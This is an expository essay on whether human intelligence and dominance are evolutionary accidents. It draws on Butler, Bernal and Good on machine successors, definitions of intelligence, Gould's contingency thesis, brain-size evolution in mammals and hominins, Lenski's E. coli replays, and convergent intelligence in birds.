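# Evolution and Intelligence Beyond Humanity: Is Human Dominance of Reasoning a Contingent Outcome?

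## What does it mean to call human dominance of reasoning contingent?

Humans are the only species known to have science, advanced technology and abstract knowledge that accumulates across generations. Their decisions also have the most influence on what happens to other species. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether this position had to arise, whether it had to fall to humans in particular, and whether it will last. Calling it contingent means that it depended on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. But people use the word for several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

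### From Butler to Good

The question is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand soon after its publication in 1859. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler asked who would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building that successor. He argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

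In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, the physicist J. D. Bernal (1929) expected humanity's successor to come from humanity itself. He imagined surgeons moving the brain into a rigid cylinder and wiring it to artificial limbs and senses. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of coming true.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough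 to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition people often omit when they quote him.

Good, Butler and Bernal imagined humans losing different things. In Good's account, humans are no longer the best thinkers but stay in command if his condition holds. In Butler's, they lose command to machines whose self-acting power would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race", so his claim is more about power than about thinking. In one of Bernal's scenarios, the unaltered part of humanity keeps the Earth as a "human zoo", run so well that nobody inside knows it is one.

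### Intelligence, and two parts of dominance

Defining intelligence by human skills would settle in advance whether human dominance of reasoning is contingent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and others. They found an individual that interacts with an external environment, tries to achieve something there, and has to learn because it does not fully know that environment beforehand. They summarized these features as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts.

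The definition doesn't specify how the agent achieves its goals. Reasoning, planning and abstract thought count because of their effects, and capacities that humans lack would count for the same reason. Speed of learning also matters, since an agent without much intelligence may eventually find the right solution by trying a vast number of them. Legg and Hutter also wanted an absolute scale. An IQ score only places a person relative to a group of other people, so it is little use for comparing beings whose performance may differ by many orders of magnitude.

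They then turned the sentence into mathematics. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that pay out a bounded total reward, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is a practical difficulty as well. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note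 that the measure is only asymptotically computable: a calculation can approach the score without ever settling it.

The informal definition is good enough to rank a person above a mouse. It is less useful for ranking an agent that is far better than people at some things and worse at others, which fairly describes present AI systems. That ranking depends on how much weight each environment gets, which is the disputed part of the definition.

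Human-level intelligence is a narrower notion. It is the general ability to learn, reason and invent that makes science and technology possible. The term refers to the ability, not its products, since people presumably had it long before anyone did science. It also differs from evolutionary success. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

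Dominance of reasoning means being both the most capable general reasoner on Earth and the one whose reasoning decides what happens. Humans now have a strong claim to both, but a reasoner can have one without the other. A chess program can beat every human player and still have no say in whether a tournament takes place. Power can also move without any formal transfer. Bernal thought that scientific bodies would probably never be more than advisory, but that real sovereignty would tend to pass to them anyway. He expected a more rational psychology to give advice more power and force less, while people came to count some concern for humanity among their private interests. A successor is whoever takes over as the dominant reasoner, whether or not humans survive the change.

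### What natural selection requires

Human intelligence is a product of evolution, so its prospects of arising depend partly on what natural selection rewards. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in a summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour.
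2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so that parents who contribute more to the next generation tend to have offspring who do so too.

The population evolves as long as the three conditions hold. Lewontin stressed how general they are. Traits can be inherited through genes or culture. Resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still favors the one that divides faster. The individuals need not be organisms, because anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve.

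One of his examples is a series of test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who gave RNA molecules an enzyme to copy them and the raw materials for new copies. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. In 41 minutes the mutant would double about twenty times and the original ten, so the mutant would multiply over a thousand times more than the original. Without the chemical, the mutation gave no advantage because both doubled every 1.0 minute.

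As with that resistance, none of the three conditions includes intelligence, and a more capable brain spreads only where, on balance, it leads to more surviving offspring.

### Two senses of contingency

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used his thought experiment of replaying the tape of life to deny that selection in the same environment would lead to the same result every time. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, distinguishes two ideas in this denial. The first, unpredictability, is that lineages with identical ancestors in identical environments can end up different, because mutations arise at random and in no fixed order. The second, causal dependence, is that where a lineage ends up depends on where it started.

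Beatty explains causal dependence with a case that lacks it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position doesn't show where it started. On Gould's view, the outcomes of evolution do depend on the starting point. Neither whales nor fish have legs, which swimming animals can do without, but whales still have a rudimentary pelvis because they descend from four-legged ancestors. Selection modified the body whales inherited without removing every trace of it.

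Together, the two ideas give a stronger notion of contingency, in which the earlier state was necessary for the outcome but did not guarantee it. Beatty's later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, describes an example in bacteria. The biologist Richard Lenski and his collaborators started twelve populations of *E. coli* from identical clones and kept them in identical conditions. The growth medium contained citrate, which the bacteria could not feed on. After 30,000 generations none of the populations could use it, but by 31,500 generations one could. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw earlier members of the successful lineage and let them evolve again. When they did, the ability to use citrate arose repeatedly. Chance events had apparently made that lineage, and no other, ready to evolve the ability.

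Whether an outcome is contingent depends on the starting date. Human-level intelligence could have been very unlikely when the first animals appeared and almost certain by the time apes were making tools. People who disagree about whether it was an accident or inevitable may simply be starting from different dates.

Scholars disagree somewhat about which idea Gould mainly had in mind. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, take his thesis to be particularly about dependence on small changes in initial conditions, though they list unpredictability and chance as further dimensions of his view. On this reading, if *Pikaia*, an early relative of the vertebrates, had died out in the Cambrian period, there might have been no vertebrates. Beatty thinks this kind of reading is incomplete. Imagining *Pikaia* gone shows how much depended on its survival, but not whether it survived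 by luck. If *Pikaia* was much better adapted than its rivals, it would survive every replay of evolution, and the vertebrates would be no accident. Beatty's point seems right, and it makes contingency fairly hard to establish, because a case for it has to show both that the outcome depended on some event and that the event could have gone the other way.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

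Arguments about the human position often slide between these claims:

- Human-level intelligence might never have arisen on Earth.
- It might have arisen in another lineage.
- The human level is not a natural maximum.
- Human dominance may end.

None of them entails any of the others. Suppose intelligence was bound to arise because any planet with animals eventually produces a talking, toolmaking species. That species could still build machines that reason better than it does and lose its position within a few centuries. Or suppose human intelligence was so unlikely that it would not arise again in a million replays of evolution. Humans could still keep their position for as long as the Earth stays habitable, because no rival ever appears.

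Some nineteenth-century believers in progress tied the origin of humans to their permanence. Drummond, in *The Arrest of the Body*, quoted the American writer John Fiske's prediction that "on the Earth there will never be a higher Creature than Man", and argued that nature had reached its goal and could go no further because organic evolution had ended with the human body. But even if evolution had been certain to produce humans, this would not show that nothing could come after them. Bernal partly agreed with Drummond, since he thought natural evolution so slow compared with technology that one might treat the body as fixed, but he concluded that further change would come by design.

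Which lineage became intelligent is also a separate question. Intelligence might have been inevitable even if its arrival in apes was chance, just as a town can be certain to elect a mayor without it being certain who will win.

Whether human intelligence is the highest possible does not settle whether humans will stay dominant. If far better minds are possible, they might never exist, or they might exist and not rule. Good's docile machine, for example, is more capable than its owners but does what they want. If no better minds are possible, humans could still lose control to equals who outnumbered them, or be wiped out by an asteroid.

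People also confuse forecasts of a more intelligent successor with judgments about it. Whether such a successor is possible, whether it is likely and whether it would be good are separate questions. In his letter, Butler considered the supremacy of machines only a matter of time and expected them to treat people kindly, but he still called for war to the death against them and the destruction of every machine.

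### Why human existence is weak evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates why with a fishing trip. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence of whether the pond contains any. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom uses the term "observation selection effect" for a similar bias that comes from the need for an observer rather than from a net, since nobody can observe from a place that produced no observers.

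Every intelligent being will trace its origin to a planet that gave rise to intelligent life, however few Earth-like planets do. The observation that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore just as expected if intelligence is extremely rare as if it is common. If humans could ask every alien civilisation whether intelligence had evolved on its planet too, all of them would answer yes, so their answers would give no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily.

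Bostrom notes that the argument applies only to comparisons between hypotheses on which intelligence would have arisen somewhere. Human existence does count against a theory that makes intelligence so improbable that the whole cosmos would most likely contain none. Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, object to the argument more broadly. They hold that the fact to explain is that intelligence arose on this particular planet, which is more probable if intelligence arises easily. Bostrom thinks they misunderstand the problem.

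If he is right, the existence of humans is very weak evidence about whether human-level intelligence was bound to arise. Better evidence would come from facts that could have been different even with observers present, such as how late in Earth's history intelligence appeared or how often other animals independently evolved parts of it.

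## Does evolution favour greater intelligence?

The history of brain size could have turned out differently even with observers present. If natural selection pushed most lineages towards greater intelligence, something like human intelligence would probably have evolved sooner or later, and it would be reasonable to expect intelligence to keep rising. But fossils and comparisons of living animals show that brains have grown faster than bodies in only a few groups of mammals, most of all in primates. Most other groups show no clear trend, and in some lineages relative brain size has fallen.

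### The ladder and the tree

The idea that life ascends towards humans is much older than the theory of evolution. In a column on a book by Gould, Science Musings (1996) describes the Great Chain of Being, an ancient ranking of creatures from the lowliest up to humans. Such a ranking is easy to read as a sequence in time, in which fish turned into reptiles, reptiles into monkeys and monkeys into people.

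Darwin's theory describes evolution as a branching tree. Each living species is the tip of a branch, and all living species have been evolving for the same length of time. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that was neither, and the chimpanzee's branch has kept evolving since the split, so a chimpanzee is not an early human. Living apes are also an unreliable guide to the brains of early hominins, the species on the human side of that split. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), the first hominins had brains of around 350 ml, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes.

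Evolution can look like steady progress when someone traces one surviving branch back and ignores the others. Horses are the usual example. Between about 55 and 20 million years ago, they weighed roughly 10 to 50 kg and showed no overall increase in size. After that, some lineages grew larger, including the one that led to modern horses, while others stayed the same size or shrank. If the only survivors had come from the dwarf genus *Nannippus*, the history of horses would not look like a trend towards large size. People who trace human ancestry back from the present make the same kind of selection, because they start from the species with the most enlarged brain.

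### Passive and driven trends

The evolutionary tree does not settle whether lineages tend to evolve larger brains. In his 1996 book *Full House*, Gould argued that progress does not dominate the history of life, even though the most complex organisms have become more complex over time. Life began near the lower limit of complexity, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own, so it could spread only towards more complex forms. In the interview *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), Gould added that life consisted only of single cells for five-sixths of its history. He also claimed that the most common (modal) level of complexity has never changed.

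An average can rise even when no lineage has any tendency to rise. Suppose 64 lineages all start at level 1, the lowest possible. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except that at level 1 the other half stay where they are.

| Steps | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
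| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.53 |

After six steps the average has more than doubled and the maximum has risen from 1 to 7, yet level 1 is still the most common. The whole rise in the average comes from lineages at the floor, where no downward moves cancel the upward ones. Had all 64 started at level 100, the average would still be 100. The lineage at level 7 is as likely to drop to 6 as to reach 8. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a similar example with body size, but there increases tend to be bigger than decreases, especially in larger species, which stretches the upper end further.

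The biologist Daniel McShea called a rise of this kind a passive trend. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction. He proposed several ways to tell the two apart. One is to look at the minimum, which stays the same in the table but usually rises in a driven trend as lineages move away from the floor. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count the increases and decreases. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) explains that McShea advised using only pairs well above the floor, because the floor blocks decreases. A third is to look at a smaller group whose values are far from the floor. If those values trail off towards the high end, as those of the whole group do, the trend is probably driven.

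None of these tests is conclusive on its own. An average can also rise because lineages with high values split more often or die out less often, even if values don't tend to rise within any lineage. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) counts this as an "active" trend but notes that McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes it.

McShea used primates to explain why the difference between driven and passive trends matters. If primate intelligence rose through a driven trend, one could expect further increases in the human lineage. If the trend was passive, species far above the lower limit of intelligence, including humans, would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

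For life as a whole, Gould's account seems right about intelligence. Most organisms are still at the minimum, which is having no brain. The cyanobacteria study found a driven trend towards complexity in bacterial genomes, so such trends need not involve brains. A trend can also be passive across all life but driven within a particular group.

### How brain size has changed

A whale has a larger brain than a mouse mainly because it has a larger body, so biologists compare an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. This comparison is only a rough guide to intelligence, because it leaves out how many neurons a brain contains and how they connect, and crows can do a lot with small brains. Still, *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) cites experimental evidence that living mammals with larger brains for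 their body size are better at solving problems.

Whether a species' brain counts as large for its body depends on how researchers calculate the expected size. For nearly a century they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of brain and body mass. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) found that a curve fits better across 4,679 species, from bees to blue whales, because brain size rises less steeply with body size in larger animals. For a sperm whale, the straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve about 7 kg. The observed value is about 7.8 kg, which is far below the straight line's prediction but slightly above the curve's.

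Fossils show that mammals' brain size relative to their bodies fell before it rose, rather than growing steadily. Bertrand and colleagues made CT scans of mammal skulls from the Paleocene, the ten million years after the mass extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and from the Eocene, which followed. Paleocene mammals had larger brains than their predecessors, but their bodies had grown even more, so their relative brain size fell. This decline remained when the researchers used different estimates of body mass and different family trees. In the Eocene, relative brain size rose independently in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and hoofed mammals, with much of the growth in the neocortex. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that large bodies were an advantage while the dinosaurs' niches were empty, and that large brains became one later, when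 competition intensified. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

An earlier study had concluded that relative brain size rose after the extinction, but it inferred this from comparative data without any Paleocene fossils. That is a reason for some caution about other reconstructions from family trees, including the one in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024). Venditti, Baker and Barton estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of a tree of 1,504 mammal species. They found a long-term rise when they pooled all mammals, but when they analysed each order separately, they found one only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and it was strongest in primates.

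Brain mass increased on over 80% of the primate branches, while body mass increased on under 65%. This resembles McShea's comparison of ancestors with descendants. It is fairly good evidence of a driven trend within primates, and Venditti and colleagues think the trend has lasted for over 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed about 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. In bats, it changed about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate, possibly because flight constrains them.

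The minimum relative brain size among mammals may have risen too. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025) reports that a few extinct mammals had smaller brains for their size than any living species in its sample. That could reflect a driven trend, but it could also mean that the smallest-brained lineages died out. Several small-brained groups that flourished in the Paleocene later disappeared.

The record for whales is less clear than it once seemed. Most researchers had identified two rapid rises in relative brain size, one when the modern groups originated about 34 million years ago and another among the ancestors of dolphins and their close relatives. In *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, Waugh and Thewissen (2021) argue that earlier studies had estimated body size inconsistently for whales living before and after the first date, which produced a spurious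 pattern. They estimated every animal's body size from the same measurement, the width of the bony joint between skull and neck.

Brain growth was most dramatic in hominins, whose average brain volume rose fourfold over some seven million years, to 1,499 ml in late Paleolithic *Homo sapiens*, and has shrunk since. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls, repeating the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, body sizes and relationships. They found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in later species such as Neanderthals, with no additional trend from earlier species to later ones. They reject the idea of one constant pressure on all hominins. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes long periods of little change, and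 growth less smooth than processes within species should produce. The disagreement depends partly on how researchers sort fossils into species, because dividing one slowly changing species into two makes growth within a species look like a jump between species.

Even close relatives of modern humans did not need large brains to survive. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* both lived within the past few hundred thousand years, when other hominins had brains more than twice as large. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives brain volumes of about 430 ml for *H. floresiensis* and 465 to 610 ml for *H. naledi*. Researchers dispute whether *H. floresiensis* had larger-brained ancestors, so its brain may not have shrunk.

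### Costs and benefits of a large brain

Brains use a lot of energy, which helps explain why they have grown larger in so few lineages. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (Klotz, 2026), citing work by Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. That is ten times the body's average per gram. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that human ancestors offset this energy use by evolving a smaller gut, which a better diet made possible. An animal that evolves a larger brain without a similar saving has less energy left for growth and reproduction.

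Large brains also have a reproductive disadvantage. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) found that primates with larger brains start breeding later, which lowers the maximum rate at which their populations can grow. But more of their young survive to adulthood, whereas fewer would survive the longer wait if large brains did nothing to protect them. In the study's most reliable model, the effect of brain size on survival was about twice that of body size.

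The best-known evidence that larger brains are beneficial comes from birds. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea that a large brain protects an animal by letting it respond flexibly to environmental stress. It found that species with larger brains for their size had lower adult mortality. The study covered 224 species, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007), which gives the example of cockatoos and certain grouse that weigh about the same, although a cockatoo's brain is three to four times as large. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017) later found that birds with larger brains for their size also live longer.

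These are correlations between species, so causation could partly run the other way. A long-lived animal has more years for the benefits of a slow-growing brain to outweigh its drawbacks, so it may be more likely to evolve one. A low death rate also does not guarantee more descendants, because slow breeding can cancel the advantage. The balance between survival and breeding differs between lineages, which fits the scattered trends in mammals better than a general push towards intelligence does.

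### Does general intelligence help a species last?

The benefits described so far go to individual animals. Klotz argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence, meaning flexible problem-solving across many domains rather than a specialised skill such as echolocation, helps a species endure. He prefers to measure success by how long a lineage lasts, because humans would win by definition if the measure were technology or control of the environment. Cyanobacteria are about 2.7 to 3.5 billion years old, horseshoe crabs over 450 million and sharks over 400 million, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old.

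Klotz also notes that the animals that survived the mass extinction 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and live in burrows or water. He finds the same broad pattern in the worse extinction 252 million years ago, and says researchers do not list brain size among the causes of survival in either case. He argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens its own species. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is at minimum an open question, and that the evidence is consistent with a negative value.

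The comparison of ages is the weakest part of the case. Sharks are a large group of species, and a group survives as long as any of its branches does. Suppose each of 100 species independently has a 1% chance of surviving some long period. Any particular species will almost certainly die out, but the chance that at least one survives is about 63%. A fairer comparison would be between *Homo sapiens* and a single species of shark, or between all mammals, which go back more than 200 million years, and all sharks. A species' present age is also a poor guide to how long it will last, because every long-lived species was once as young as *Homo sapiens* is now, at about 300,000 years.

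The long-lived groups are also a selected sample, since other groups without general intelligence, such as trilobites, went extinct. Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long, whereas no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but only one generally intelligent lineage is known, and it is young.

Past mass extinctions can't show whether general intelligence helps a species survive, because no species alive during them had it. At most they can show whether differences in brain size mattered. Klotz finds it revealing that brain size is missing from the lists of survival factors, but researchers could hardly have tested it well. Bertrand and colleagues note that good mammal skulls from just after the last mass extinction are notoriously rare. The skulls they did find partly support Klotz, since mammals spread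 into the habitats left empty by the extinction without evolving larger brains relative to their bodies. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) adds that large brains, which use a lot of energy, would probably have harmed early placental mammals after the impact.

A more recent wave of extinctions shows the opposite pattern. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 that are still alive. The extinct species tended to have larger bodies and smaller brains for their size. The survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct species of similar size in the simplest model, 53% larger after allowing for differences between orders, and 14% larger after a full correction for shared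 ancestry. The last figure is the fairest measure because related species are not independent cases, and the difference was still statistically significant. The extinctions also raised the average relative brain size among large mammals without requiring any species to evolve a larger brain, as in an active trend that McShea would not call driven.

Large brains may have helped because the likely dangers were human hunters and a changing climate, which animals can partly deal with by changing their behaviour, though this is harder when most of the food has gone. That explanation would fit Klotz's view that the value of intelligence depends on the situation, but it counts against any general claim that clever animals are more fragile. Klotz cites a 2016 study for that claim, in which Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction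 today because they breed slowly. Dembitzer and colleagues found no sign that slow breeding outweighed the advantage of a large brain in the period they studied, and *Slowly but Surely* cites evidence that larger-brained primates and birds have more stable populations. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (2022) found that larger-brained parrot species live longer, but notes that longer-lived species are also more likely to be under threat.

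Klotz's argument about self-made threats is stronger. No other species has built anything like a nuclear arsenal, and nothing guarantees that people will learn to manage such dangers faster than they create them. Still, organisms without intelligence can also transform their surroundings dangerously. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to many microbes of the time. Intelligence also offers protection that no other trait can, since only a technological species could deflect an asteroid. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view, but answers that no species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction. He adds that knowledge passed on through culture might help humans do so, but that it also spreads dangerous technology.

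Persistence is only one measure of success, as Klotz himself says. Measured by population, humans have done very well for a large animal, growing from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to over eight billion. More importantly, natural selection favours traits that increase the number of surviving offspring, whatever happens to the species later. It could therefore have favoured greater intelligence in human ancestors for millions of years even if that intelligence eventually destroys their descendants.

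## Would human-level intelligence evolve again?

Natural selection favoured greater intelligence in one line of apes, but nobody can rerun Earth's history to see whether it would do so again. The evidence comes from experiments that replay evolution on a small scale in bacteria, and from distantly related animals that evolved intelligence separately. It suggests that flexible, problem-solving minds are fairly likely to evolve again, but it is much less certain that they would go on to build science and technology.

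### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

Gould set out his thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old. Its animals had a wide range of body plans, and Gould thought that luck rather than merit largely decided which left descendants. He argued that if someone replayed the tape of life from that point, different animals would survive and all later life would be different. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, quote what he expected from a million such replays: "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

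The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris had described many of the same fossils but came to the opposite conclusion. His main evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, each evolved a camera-like eye. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish in extreme environments, summarizes his reasoning that there are finite numbers of niches and of engineering solutions to the problems they pose, so evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that something like humans was nearly inevitable once life began, though he thought life itself might be so rare that humans are alone in the universe.

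Gould and Conway Morris partly had different outcomes in mind. Gould doubted that a particular species would return, whereas Conway Morris expected some species to end up with similar abilities. Both could be right, because a replay of evolution that produced no apes could still produce a toolmaker. Very different animals can evolve similar abilities. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger.

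A list of convergent traits does not show how likely convergence is, because it leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and evolved something else, or nothing. Blount and his co-authors say that the frequency of convergence in nature is hard to measure, but they find that closely related lineages tend to evolve the same solutions more often than distant ones do. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that similar traits in separate species have often come from independent mutations in the same genes. Relatives start with similar genes, so shared history may explain part of the convergence that seems to come from selection.

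### One species in fifty billion

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether a search for alien radio signals could succeed, and disagreed about what Earth's record implies for intelligence elsewhere. Their exchange, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), was first printed in a newsletter in 1995.

Mayr looked at how often high intelligence has evolved on Earth. Of some 60 to 80 early animal lineages, only one produced what he called genuine intelligence, and within that lineage it arose only among the vertebrates, within them only among the mammals, and within those only among the primates. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, only one of which founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved scores of times. He could think of only two explanations for the difference: either selection does not favour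 high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

Sagan replied that the search was for any creature that could build a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry, and not just for humans. Each route to such a creature might be unlikely, but there could be a great many routes. He also thought Mayr was using the example of Earth selectively. If we can generalize from Earth, then planets full of species produce a technological one well before their star dies. Otherwise, the figure of one in 50 billion can't be applied to other planets either.

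Sagan was right about Mayr's figure of 50 billion species that failed to produce a civilisation. A planet can be likely to produce one even if each of its species is very unlikely to. The 50 billion species also amount to far fewer independent trials, because species inherit most of their traits from common ancestors.

But Sagan's own estimate was no better founded. He supposed that a planet has about a 50% chance of producing technological intelligence within five billion years, based on how long it took on Earth. But Earth is the one planet where we were certain to find that it had evolved, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to look. He also claimed that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Other things are seldom equal, because a large brain has drawbacks, and Mayr could point out that most living things do well without one.

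### Reruns with bacteria

Gould thought that nobody could perform his experiment. Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* are the nearest thing to it, though on a tiny scale. Only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, by generation 31,500. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations for why this took so long and happened only once. The ability may have required a single, extraordinarily rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria with the right earlier mutations.

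Rerunning evolution from frozen samples could distinguish between these explanations. A single rare mutation should be equally rare whichever generation the rerun started from, but if history mattered, citrate use should evolve more often from later generations. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. They also reran the population's evolution thousands of times from 16 points in its past. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so by then at least one mutation had made it easier to evolve.

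Later work reviewed by Blount, Lenski and Losos showed how much timing mattered. Using citrate would have helped the ancestor slightly, but mutations that improved growth on glucose, the main food in the flask, helped much more, so any early citrate user would have been outcompeted. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, at a time when no strong competitor was spreading through the population, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

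In most other respects the twelve populations evolved similarly. All of them grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor, and many of their useful mutations are in the same genes. After 2,000 generations, researchers moved bacteria from each population to a different sugar, maltose. The populations differed greatly at first in how well they coped, but after another 1,000 generations the differences had shrunk considerably. Conway Morris could cite these results as evidence that evolution tends to converge, while Gould could cite the citrate result as evidence that it depends on chance events.

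Researchers also dispute how rare citrate use is. *E. coli* already has a gene for taking in citrate but normally uses it only where there is no oxygen. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes an experiment in which citrate was the bacteria's only source of carbon. Mutants that could live on it appeared within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of genetic change as in Lenski's flasks. This shows that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was partly due to the conditions, because his bacteria had an easier food to compete for. It does not undermine the reruns, which compared bacteria from different dates under the same conditions.

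Bacteria are still a poor guide to how minds evolve. A bacterium that feeds on citrate has switched on a gene it already had, whereas a larger and more capable brain needs many coordinated changes in anatomy, growth and behaviour. Bacteria also don't develop from embryos, and the way an animal develops makes some changes much easier than others. Lenski's populations live in flasks without predators, parental care or social rivals, and their 65,000 generations correspond to only about 1.6 million years of human evolution. The experiment shows that an outcome can depend on earlier accidents even under strong selection, but it can't show how much human intelligence depended on them.

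### Clever animals on distant branches

A more direct approach is to look for intelligence in animals whose last common ancestor with humans had little of it. For crows, that ancestor was a lizard-like creature that lived about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that crows count and use tools and that ravens plan for the future. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does about the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

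Some famous results with crows and ravens may have simpler explanations. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species routinely bend the twigs they use as tools, so she may not have invented anything. In 2017 ravens in Sweden chose a tool and kept it for a task up to 17 hours later, but critics attribute this to learned associations rather than foresight. The leaf tools of wild New Caledonian crows differ between regions, possibly because designs have improved over generations, but nobody has seen a crow improve on another's design.

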